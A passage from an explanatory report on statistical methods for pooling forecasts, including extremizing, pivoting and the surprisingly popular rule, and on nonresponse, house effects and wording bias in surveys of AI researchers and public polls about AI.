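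If $n$ forecasters start at a probability of 1/2 and their evidence is independent given the outcome, the geometric mean of their odds should be raised to the power $n$. Their evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, and taking the geometric mean divides this sum by $n$. Ten such forecasters who each say 60% together justify a forecast of 98%, but only 60% if they all relied on the same report.

Averaging can be too cautious even when every forecaster is calibrated. If two forecasters each see a separate flip and both flips come up heads, their average forecast is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed in 80% of such cases. If one flip comes up heads and the other tails, the average is 1/3, although the coin is certainly fair. The average has an expected Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.110 after extremizing with $a=2$ and 0.100 for someone who saw both flips. According to *Forecasting* (2020),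 a review of forecasting methods, average probabilities become more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that averaging can give too little weight to what only one forecaster knows. It therefore calls the common explanation, that the mean counts shared evidence too many times, not entirely accurate.

### A model of overlapping evidence

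Satopää and colleagues wanted to derive the amount of extremizing from the forecasters' evidence instead of choosing it by trial and error. Their partial-information model treats the evidence as a large pool of small pieces, each counting for or against the event. The event happens if all the pieces add up to a positive number. Each forecaster sees the total of only some of the pieces and reports the probability of the event given that total.

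In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a fraction $\delta$ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction $\lambda$ of their evidence in common. The starting probability is 1/2. The model converts probabilities to probits, a scale based on the normal distribution that behaves much like log-odds. The best pooled forecast multiplies the average probit by

$$\alpha=\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma\delta}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\lambda}.$$

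$\gamma$ has the same formula as the effective number of respondents, with overlapping evidence in place of correlated errors. The more evidence respondents share, the less the forecaster should extremize.

The table applies the formula to ten forecasters who each see 10% of the evidence and whose average, on the probit scale, corresponds to 2/3.

| Evidence that any two forecasters share | Multiplier $\alpha$ | Pooled forecast |
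|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 79% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 97% |

A forecaster can estimate $\delta$ and $\lambda$ from the answers to a single question because, in the model, people who have seen more evidence tend to give answers further from 1/2, and people who share evidence tend to give similar answers. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumption that everyone is calibrated. If respondents write 0% or 100% out of haste, the model will treat them as unusually well informed.

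Satopää and colleagues tried the model on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They used 44 superforecasters' answers to 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. On average, 24 people answered each question.

| Method | Brier score |
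|---|---|
| Overall share of events that happened, used for every question | 0.152 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.132 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.128 |
| Average of probits | 0.128 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 |

The model did best, but its lead over averaging log-odds was small for a sample of 123 questions, and the comparison was meant as an illustration rather than a thorough test. Only 23 of the events happened, so a method that moved forecasts already below 50% closer to zero would have improved the score on most questions, regardless of what evidence the superforecasters had.

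Other studies of the project's data found that extremizing generally improved average forecasts, but that the average of a team of superforecasters often needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of evidence each superforecaster used and to their teamwork. Once team members have shared what they know, each person's forecast reflects most of the group's evidence, so extremizing adds little. People who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less extremizing.

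This suggests treating AI surveys differently depending on how they were run. XPT participants debated their forecasts, so extremizing their pooled answers would probably count much of the same evidence twice. ESPAI respondents answer alone, so they may draw on more separate evidence, but they read many of the same papers. A forecaster would need to know how much their evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

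### What extremizing can guarantee

The partial-information model assumes a particular kind of evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked what a pooling rule can guarantee across a broad range of cases. Their experts forecast the expected value of some quantity $Y$, which includes probabilities if $Y$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Let $\mu$ be the starting forecast, $X$ the pooled forecast, and $Y^*$ the forecast of someone who knew everything the experts knew. They score a rule by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

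$$\frac{E[(Y-\mu)^2]-E[(Y-X)^2]}{E[(Y-\mu)^2]-E[(Y-Y^*)^2]}.$$

A score of 0 is no better than the starting forecast, and a score of 1 is as good as having all the evidence.

Without any restriction on the evidence, no rule can guarantee a score above 0. Suppose two experts each see a separate coin flip, and the event happens exactly when the flips differ. One flip alone gives no information about the event, so both experts always forecast 1/2. The two flips together determine the answer, but no rule can recover it from the forecasts.

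Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require that experts' evidence has diminishing returns, in a form they call projective substitutes. One group of experts predicts what another group believes. If both groups then learn what a further expert knows, the predictions must be at least as accurate on average as before. This rules out the two coin flips above, where each piece of evidence is valuable only when combined with the other.

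Under this condition, they compare the plain average with an average that moves away from the starting forecast by a factor $d$:

$$X=\bar p+(d-1)(\bar p-\mu).$$

The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees, and the largest share that any rule can guarantee using only the forecasts.

| Experts | One expert chosen at random | Plain average | Upper limit if only the forecasts are known | Extremized average with a known starting forecast |
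|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 31.4% |

Extremizing from a known starting forecast has a better guarantee than any rule that doesn't use that forecast. Without it, a forecaster can hardly improve on the guarantee for a plain average.

One of their examples shows why. Two experts each see a different number drawn from a normal distribution and must forecast the sum of the two. Each adds the number they saw to the average they expect for the other. Suppose their forecasts are 12 and 13. If their starting forecast of the sum was 12, or 6 for each number, they saw 6 and 7, and the sum is 13. If it was 13, or 6.5 for each number, they saw 5.5 and 6.5, and the sum is 12. The average forecast of 12.5 is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and we can't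 tell from the two forecasts alone which case we are in.

The recommended factor $d$ is about 1.29 for two experts and approaches 1.73 as the number of experts grows. It stays that low because a fixed factor has to work for both shared and separate evidence. The best factor is $k$ when $k$ experts each hold a separate part of a sum, and 1 when they all have the same evidence.

These guarantees are for the worst case, so typical results may be much better. The guarantees become weak in large surveys. With 1,714 experts, the number who answered on HLMI in 2023, extremizing guarantees only about 0.15% of the possible improvement. For three or more experts, the upper limits come from examples with unbounded quantities, so they may not apply exactly to probabilities. But the unknown starting point remains a problem, and an especially serious one for AI forecasts.

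### Extremizing forecasts about AI

The median ESPAI answer on human extinction or disempowerment was 5% in 2023. With $a=2$, the standard formula turns this into 0.28%, because it squares the odds of 1 to 19. The formula assumes that respondents started at 50%, so it treats 5% as strong evidence against the outcome. Few people would start there for human extinction. If respondents started at 1% and their evidence moved them up to 5%, combining their separate evidence should give more than 5%.

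Neyman describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for those who have it as for those who don't. A positive result raises the probability to about 1%. Suppose two doctors each have a positive result from such a test, and each says 1%. If the tests are independent, the combined probability is about 9%, but the standard formula with $a=2$ gives 0.01%, which moves the probability in the wrong direction. If the second test gives a false positive whenever the first does, the right answer is still 1%, and treating the tests as independent would make the probability too high.

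A better formula moves the forecast away from the actual starting probability. Let $o_0$ be the starting odds and $o$ the pooled odds. The extremized odds are

$$\hat o=o_0\left(\frac{o}{o_0}\right)^a.$$

With starting odds of 1 to 1, this formula is the same as the standard one. With starting odds of 1 to 999 and $a=2$, it gives the right answer for the two independent tests. The table applies it to a pooled forecast of 5%.

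| Assumed starting probability | $a=1.5$ | $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 73% |

The starting probability affects the result far more than the survey does. Respondents might base their starting probability on how often species die out, on how often new technologies have caused disasters, or on nothing in particular. They probably don't all start from the same number, although the formula assumes they do.

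Neyman and Roughgarden's version is less sensitive because it moves the probability itself instead of the odds. With a starting probability of 1% and a factor of 1.73, it raises 5% to 7.9%. But with a starting probability of 50%, the same factor lowers 5% to −28%, which is not a possible probability, so a forecaster would have to replace it with zero.

The standard formula causes another problem when applied to milestone dates. Applying it with $a=2$ to every year of the 2023 HLMI curve leaves the 50% date at 2047, but lowers the probability by 2031 from 20% to 6% and raises the probability by 2110 from 80% to 94%. The chance of HLMI arriving between those years rises from 60% to 88%. Yet the formula assumes a starting probability of 50% for both 2031 and 2110, which would mean that respondents began by ruling out HLMI in the 79 years between. A consistent correction needs a starting curve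 that rises over time, and there is no obvious one for HLMI.

The forecaster must still choose $a$, even when the starting probability is known. The usual method is to find the value that would have worked best on settled questions. For example, if the pooled forecast was 70% on each of 20 questions, the best value of $a$ depends on how many of the 20 events happened.

| Events that happened, out of 20 | Value of $a$ that fits best |
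|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 2.0 |

If the pooled forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the questions were independent, results from 12 to 16 would be unremarkable. Twenty questions are therefore too few to show whether the forecaster should extremize the forecasts or move them towards 50%. Few of the long-run questions in surveys about AI have been settled, and a value fitted to short-range questions may not suit long-run ones. Unless the forecaster has good evidence about both the starting probability and the overlap, it is safer to report the pooled forecast without extremizing it and show any extremized version separately.

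### Asking respondents to predict the average answer

Survey organisers can learn more about shared evidence by asking respondents for the average estimate they expect from everyone else, as well as their own best estimate. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use the gap between the two in a method called pivoting.

Suppose many people estimate how often a biased coin lands on heads. They all see the same set of flips, which suggests 20%. Each person also sees some private flips, and the coin's true rate is 40%. If everyone gives half the weight to each source, the average answer is

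$$\tfrac12\times20\%+\tfrac12\times40\%=30\%.$$

The average is too low because everyone included the same misleading flips. To predict the other answers, each person uses the shared 20% and their own best guess about what the others saw privately. Those guesses average 30%, so the average prediction is

$$\tfrac12\times20\%+\tfrac12\times30\%=25\%.$$

The predictions are closer to the shared evidence than the answers are, and the gap shows which way the private evidence points. The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds the gap to the average answer:

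$$30\%+(30\%-25\%)=35\%.$$

This is closer to the truth, but still too low. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the full correction for a large crowd. Let $q$ be the share of people who have private evidence and $w$ the weight they give it. If $\bar f$ is the average answer and $\bar g$ the average prediction, the best estimate is

$$\bar f+\frac{1}{qw}(\bar f-\bar g).$$

In the coin example, $q$ is 1 and $w$ is 1/2, so the forecaster should add twice the gap, which gives exactly 40%. In a real survey, nobody knows $q$ or $w$. The minimal pivot assumes both are 1, which makes the correction as small as possible. Rilling proposes always adding twice the gap, and calls this the neutral pivot. He proves that, in his model of a large crowd, two is the largest fixed multiple of the gap that never gives a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

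Unlike the standard extremizing formula, pivoting doesn't need a starting probability. If the average answer is 5% and respondents predicted that it would be 3%, the minimal pivot gives 7%. If they predicted 8%, it gives 2%.

Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. The table shows the root mean squared error for some of them, in units that differ by task.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
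|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads, everyone has private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| General knowledge, first difficulty level | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
| General knowledge, fifth difficulty level | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

Both corrections beat the simple average in all twelve experiments, and in eight of them the neutral pivot was the best of all the methods he compared. In nine experiments, the best multiple in hindsight was above two, so even the neutral pivot usually corrected too little.

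The improvement was large in the coin experiment, where the organisers gave each person private evidence. It was much smaller for basketball games, the only tasks that involved predicting future events. Forecasts about AI also concern future events, so these results give little reason to expect a large improvement in them.

Pivoting may also help less with rare events. In Palley and Soll's study of 72 biased coins, the minimal pivot worked best for coins that landed on heads about half the time, and less well for those near 0% or 100%. Both the answers and the predictions had drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Extremizing, by contrast, helps most near 0% and 100%.

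In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) instead use the predictions to calculate a weighted average that gives more weight to respondents whose answers seem to contain better evidence. In Rilling's comparison, their average also beat the simple average in all twelve experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the improvements since Palley and Soll's work mild.

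### The surprisingly popular answer

A confident majority can be wrong, as the German students were about the official language of the United States. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a rule for such cases. Respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than they predicted.

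*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) explains the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but most people say it is. In the paper's simplified model, respondents start with a 7/12 probability that the answer is yes. They also know that 20/21 of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 2/3 would if it weren't.

1. Someone whose own evidence points to yes updates to a 2/3 probability that Philadelphia is the capital. Weighting the two possible vote shares by this probability, they predict that 86% will vote yes.
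2. Someone whose evidence points to no updates to a 5/6 probability that it isn't. They predict that 71% will vote yes.
3. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 2/3 of people vote yes. The average prediction is therefore 2/3 × 86% + 1/3 × 71% = 81%.
4. Only 67% vote yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the rule selects it.

A simple majority vote would get this wrong, and so would a vote weighted by these confidence levels. The rule works because every prediction lies between the vote share expected if the answer is yes and the share expected if it is no. The actual vote matches the share expected under the correct answer, so that answer gets more votes than respondents predicted on average.

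McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, with between 50 and 90 questions in each study. MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. If a majority vote got 20 out of 100 questions wrong, a 21.3% reduction would leave about 16 wrong.

In the art studies, professionals and members of the public judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. Most people underestimated prices, and majority voting made this bias worse, whereas choosing the surprisingly popular answer removed it. When dermatologists judged skin lesions, the surprisingly popular rule did best, but its advantage wasn't statistically significant. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* suggests this was because all the participants were experts, so their knowledge varied less.

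This is a concern for surveys of AI researchers, who are also all experts of a kind. On the Philadelphia question, the rule also benefits from respondents who know the answer and know that others often get it wrong, but nobody knows what year HLMI will arrive. The rule also chooses an answer without giving it a probability, so it could select "HLMI by 2050" without showing whether the chance is 55% or 95%.

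### Mistakes that everyone makes

Pivoting can correct the average when shared evidence is misleading and private evidence is sound, but not when the same mistake affects both. Suppose everyone in the coin example misreads the results in a way that adds 10 points to every answer and every prediction. The average answer becomes 40% and the average prediction 35%. The gap between them is the same as before, so the neutral pivot also rises by the full 10 points, from 40% to 50%.

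Extremizing can make such a mistake worse. If a careful judge would say 60% and a shared error raises every answer to 70%, extremizing from 1/2 with $a=2$ produces 84%. The surprisingly popular rule also fails if nobody's vote depends on the truth, because the votes then contain no evidence about it.

These methods also need suitable questions. In its scenario question, LEAP asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in 2030, but not to give their own probability of each scenario. Pivoting can't use these answers because they predict a future vote and aren't paired with personal forecasts.

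Organisers who wanted to use pivoting for a question like ESPAI's on extinction would also have to explain what they mean by an average. If respondents predicted an average of 5%, because they had the typical answer in mind or remembered the published 2023 median, the minimal pivot would raise the 2023 mean from 16.2% to 27.4%. That increase would come from confusing the median with the mean, not from respondents' private evidence. Asking for the median instead wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the theory behind pivoting is about means. Organisers could use shorter-range forecasts to test whether respondents understand the question before relying on it for extinction.

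## Who answers expert surveys and public polls

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to ESPAI don't answer. If those who answer hold different views from those who don't, the pooled forecast misrepresents researchers even when every respondent is careful and honest. Sending more invitations doesn't solve this, because the additional respondents select themselves in the same way.

### How large the error can be

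The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Let $G$ be a person's opinion, such as the probability they give to human extinction. Let $R$ be 1 if the person answers the survey and 0 if not, and let $f$ be the fraction who answer. The average opinion among those who answer is the population average of $RG$ divided by $f$, so the error of the sample mean is

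$$\frac{E[RG]}{f}-E[G]=\frac{E[RG]-f\,E[G]}{f}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.$$

The covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ between answering and opinion, multiplied by the standard deviations of $R$ and $G$. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, the error is therefore

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of respondents, so inviting ten times as many people doesn't change the error if $f$ and $\rho$ stay the same.

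A random sample of $m$ people from a large population has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

$$m=\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}.$$

For the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, according to Portfolio, so $f$ is about 10.3%. If $\rho$ is 0.05, which is an assumption, the responses are worth about 46 random ones:

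$$\frac{0.103}{0.897\times0.05^2}\approx 46.$$

AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents reported in its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. If the same share of non-respondents as of respondents was ineligible, $f$ is still 10.3%. If all the non-respondents were eligible, $f$ falls to 8.1% and the sample is worth about 35 random respondents.

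A modest difference in response rates between worried researchers and others is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. The table assumes that half of all invited researchers are worried about AI and that 10.3% of all those invited respond.

| Correlation | Response rate, worried | Response rate, unworried | Worried share of respondents | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 1,151 |
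| 0.02 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 52.9% | 288 |
| 0.05 | 11.8% | 8.8% | 57.4% | 46 |
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 7.3% | 64.7% | 12 |

The error can also change a median. Across the three versions of the extinction question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If answering the survey has a correlation of 0.05 with holding that view, the true share among researchers is about 44%, and their median is below 10%.

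### Evidence about ESPAI's respondents

AI Impacts can't calculate $\rho$ because it doesn't know what the non-respondents think. But in 2023 it looked up personal details for many of them, and Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

The two notable exceptions were women, who were about 66% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia, who were 84% as likely, according to AI Impacts. The women who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate reduced their share to about 6.6%. Even if their mean answer on extinction differed from the men's by 10 percentage points, the lower response rate would move the overall mean by only about 0.3 points. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected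 HLMI sooner and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast slightly earlier and more pessimistic.

Critics worry more about differences in opinion than in gender or education. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), the post that announced the 2023 results, objected to the 15% response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. If, for illustration, concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others and made up 40% of respondents, their true share would be about 18%, which is still a sizeable minority. At a 15% response rate, that implies a correlation of about 0.24 between being concerned and responding, nearly five times the value assumed above.

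AI Impacts argues that selection on this scale is unlikely. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders, so that people without a special interest would also take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Extinction first came up on the third page, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

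Few people can therefore have left because of the extinction questions. Some may have declined earlier because they recognised the organisers or remembered a previous survey. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although it says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024, it asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 explained, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

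AI Impacts says that motives of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks this unlikely. If that 10% would all have put the chance of extinction at 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 2024 mean on the general extinction question would fall from 18.3% to 16.7%.

AI Impacts also checked whether people with a special interest in AI risk were responsible for the 5% median in 2023. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median among those who had thought little or very little about them was also 5%. This is good evidence that the most interested respondents didn't produce the median, but the less interested ones could still be self-selected. A researcher who feels vaguely uneasy about AI may be more likely to open the survey than one who finds the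 subject overblown, even if neither has thought about it much.

The median is also an insensitive test. So many people answer exactly 5% that, by AI Impacts' calculation, the 45th percentile was also 5%. This makes the published median robust to moderate selection, but it also means two groups can have the same median and different means.

### What the response rate can and cannot show

AI Impacts defends its response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. It cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%, though about 10% would be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI but a response rate of only 4%. If the correlation between responding and the answer were 0.05 in both surveys, the ESPAI would be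 as accurate as a random sample of 71 people, and the larger survey as accurate as a random sample of 17.

However, there is no particular reason to expect the same correlation in both. Suppose half of researchers are worried, and the worried half are 1.35 times as likely to respond as the rest. About 57% of respondents will then be worried, whether the overall response rate is 4% or 40%. The response rate alone therefore doesn't show how large the error is, though a low rate leaves room for a larger one.

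A better test would be to raise the response rate among a random group of invited researchers and see whether the answers change. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to respond. If the extra respondents gave lower probabilities of extinction, the difference would help a forecaster estimate the views of those who still didn't respond.

Until then, changes between survey rounds are also hard to interpret. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. If the standard deviation of researchers' opinions was 22 percentage points in both years, a constant correlation of 0.05 would mean the error grew from 2.6 to 3.2 points, which would explain less than a third of the increase. But if the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.073, selection could explain all of it. A change this small therefore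 doesn't establish that researchers became more worried, though they may well have.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers also suspect the survey of an alarmist bias, partly because AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a pessimistic outlook on AI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because it can easily find funding for this work, and that much of the money goes to respondents. The evidence on response rates can't settle this dispute, since a biased organiser could also influence the results through the choice of questions.

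### Who counts as an expert

Researchers can also be missing because nobody invited them, which reminders and payments can't fix. In 2023, AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors on its list, so missing addresses are a minor problem. The list itself is a bigger problem because it contains only people who had recently published at six academic venues. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

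It is hard to know which way their absence moves the forecast. Portfolio also notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies do. If the companies' researchers agree with their leaders, including more of them would make the HLMI date earlier. They may also know about systems their employers haven't released. But they have a financial interest in the technology's success, and leaders trying to attract investors may be more optimistic than their staff.

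The available comparisons offer only limited reassurance. When AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new and original venues held similar opinions. The median probability given for extinction was at least 5% among respondents in both industry and academia. But everyone in these comparisons had published at an academic venue, so the results provide little evidence about people who no longer publish.

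The right group to ask also depends on the event. AI researchers are an obvious choice for the date of HLMI, which concerns what machines can do, though Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know less about the non-technical factors that affect progress. Mass unemployment also depends on wages, regulation and how quickly firms change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes economists among its experts for questions like these.

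A forecaster can sometimes split a question between two kinds of expert. For AI to put a tenth of workers out of a job by 2040, it must be able to do their work by then. The probability of such job losses is therefore

$$P(\text{AI can do the work})\times P(\text{job losses}\mid\text{AI can do the work}).$$

As a hypothetical example, if AI researchers put the first at 40% and labour economists put the second at 25%, multiplying them gives 10%. This only works if both groups mean the same thing by "can do the work".

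GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries. They judged that, without further action, 18 of 24 types of risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which the study defined as over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm.

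These people have studied the risks more closely than most AI researchers but, like the XPT's AI experts, may have entered the field because they were already worried. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't remove that selection effect. Asking only AI researchers wouldn't fix it either, since people who expect AI to be disastrous may be less likely to go into building it.

### Reweighting the answers

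If some groups respond less often than others, a forecaster can give their members more weight. Let $W_g$ be group $g$'s known share of the population and $\bar G_g$ the average answer of its respondents. The reweighted average is

$$\hat G=\sum_g W_g\,\bar G_g.$$

Suppose organisers ask 600 academics and 400 company researchers for the probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2040. The figures in the table are invented, and in a real survey nobody would know those in the last row.

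| | Academics | Company researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Responded | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Average answer of respondents | 30% | 50% | 33.6% |
| Average opinion of all invited | 25% | 40% | 31% |

In this example, company researchers make up 40% of those invited but only 18% of respondents, which pulls the simple average down to 33.6%. Reweighting the groups to match the invitations gives 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. That would be right if the respondents were typical of their groups, but in both groups, people who expect the milestone soon were more likely to respond. The true average is 31%, so reweighting makes the forecast worse.

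The simple average contained two errors that partly cancelled. Having too few company researchers lowered it by 4.4 points, and selection within the groups raised it by 7. Reweighting removed only the first error, so it moved the average further from the truth. In other surveys the two errors point the same way, and reweighting brings the result closer to the truth. A forecaster can't tell from the answers which case applies.

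Reweighting also makes the average less precise, because it depends more on a few people. Here, each company researcher counts three times as much as each academic. By Leslie Kish's standard formula, the 110 weighted responses are about as precise as 83 equally weighted ones.

A forecaster could reweight ESPAI by gender and place of undergraduate study, since AI Impacts has compared respondents with non-respondents on both. But critics suspect that worry about AI affects who responds, and a forecaster can't reweight by worry because nobody knows what share of all researchers are worried. There is also no census of AI experts, so a forecaster must decide how much weight to give those at frontier companies.

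### House effects in public polls

National pollsters have an easier job in one respect, because governments publish the age, sex, education and location of the whole adult population. Almost all pollsters reweight by some of these. But adults of the same age and education can still differ in their interest in technology, and people who join online panels may be more comfortable with it than those who don't.

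Pollsters handle such problems in different ways, so each tends to have a house effect, a consistent lean in one direction. One may recruit from volunteers on the internet and another from random addresses. One may also offer a "don't know" option when another doesn't, which can change the results as much as who responds. The result of pollster $j$ can be written as

$$y_j=T+b+h_j+e_j,$$

where $T$ is the true figure for the population, $b$ is an error that all pollsters share, $h_j$ is the house effect, and $e_j$ is the random error from questioning a limited number of people. The usual margin of error covers only $e_j$.

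Suppose the shared error, the house effects and the random error are all independent, with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 1.5 percentage points.

| Polls averaged | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One poll | 3.2 points |
| Ten polls by the same pollster | 2.9 points |
| Ten polls by ten pollsters | 2.2 points |
| Any number of polls by any number of pollsters | At least 2 points |

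Ten polls by different pollsters are more accurate than ten by the same one because the house effects partly cancel.

A forecaster can estimate house effects by comparing pollsters that ask the same question. If three pollsters regularly find that 40%, 46% and 49% of adults expect AI to do more harm than good, their average is 45%, and their apparent house effects are −5, +1 and +4 points. But these effects are measured only relative to the average. If the true figure is 38%, all three pollsters are too high, and the one furthest from the average is the most accurate. House effects matter less when a forecaster wants to measure change, because a pollster's house effect, if it stays constant, cancels out when the forecaster subtracts one of its results from the next.

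### Elections as a test of polling error

Elections also reveal the shared error, because the count shows how people voted. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014. The polls' root mean squared error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most of the stated margins implied.

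A poll of 800 people that puts a candidate at 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a stated margin of error of plus or minus 3.5 points. If the typical error is 3.5 points instead of 1.8, the margin needs to be about 7 points. Much of the additional error was common to polls of the same race, and it moved them all in the same direction by about 2 points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest this happens because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

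Polls about AI can't be checked against a full count, as election polls can, because nobody ever asks every adult whether AI will do more harm than good. Later events don't provide a check either. Mass unemployment caused by AI in 2035 would justify the public's fears in 2026, but it wouldn't show whether the 2026 polls measured those fears correctly. Without such a check, pollsters can't use past misses to improve their methods, as they can after an election.

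Doubling the stated margin is a reasonable starting point for an AI poll, so a poll of 1,000 adults would have a margin of about 6 points instead of 3. The true factor could be lower, because pollsters who ask about AI don't have to guess who will vote. It could also be higher, because most people have firmer views about candidates than about AI, and because nothing has exposed the pollsters' shared errors.

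Organisers can partly check a poll's sample by asking a question whose answer for the whole population is known from official records, such as whether the respondent holds a passport. If far too many respondents do, the sample is unusual in at least one way. A correct figure is weaker evidence that the sample is representative, because it could still contain too many people who are worried about AI.

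## How question wording moves the forecast

The wording of a survey's questions could bias the forecast in one direction even if every AI researcher answered. Everyone who sees the same version shares this bias, so a larger sample doesn't remove it. Organisers can measure part of it by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups.

The average answer to version $v$ of a question can be written as

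$$\bar y_v=T+b+w_v+\bar e_v,$$

where $T$ is the answer a careful judge would give, $b$ is the error common to all versions, $w_v$ is the effect of that version's wording, and $\bar e_v$ is what remains of individual noise after averaging. Subtracting one version's average from another's cancels $T$ and $b$:

$$\bar y_1-\bar y_2=(w_1-w_2)+(\bar e_1-\bar e_2).$$

Suppose two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people each answer a different wording of a question. If individual answers have standard deviation $s$, the noise in the gap between the groups' average answers has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$. With groups of 837 and 875 people and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that is about 1.5 points, so a gap of 10 points must come mostly from the wording. The gap doesn't show which wording gives the more accurate answer, but at least one must be off by at least half the gap.

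### Probabilities for set years, or years for set probabilities

ESPAI asks about timing in two ways, which produce very different dates. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report, the pooled curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years (2057) when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and after 17 years (2040) when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

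The effect is just as clear for single occupations. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski looked at when respondents expected AI to be able to do a retail salesperson's job. Among those who gave probabilities, the median probability for 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, only about 15% put the date for a 50% chance later than 2043.

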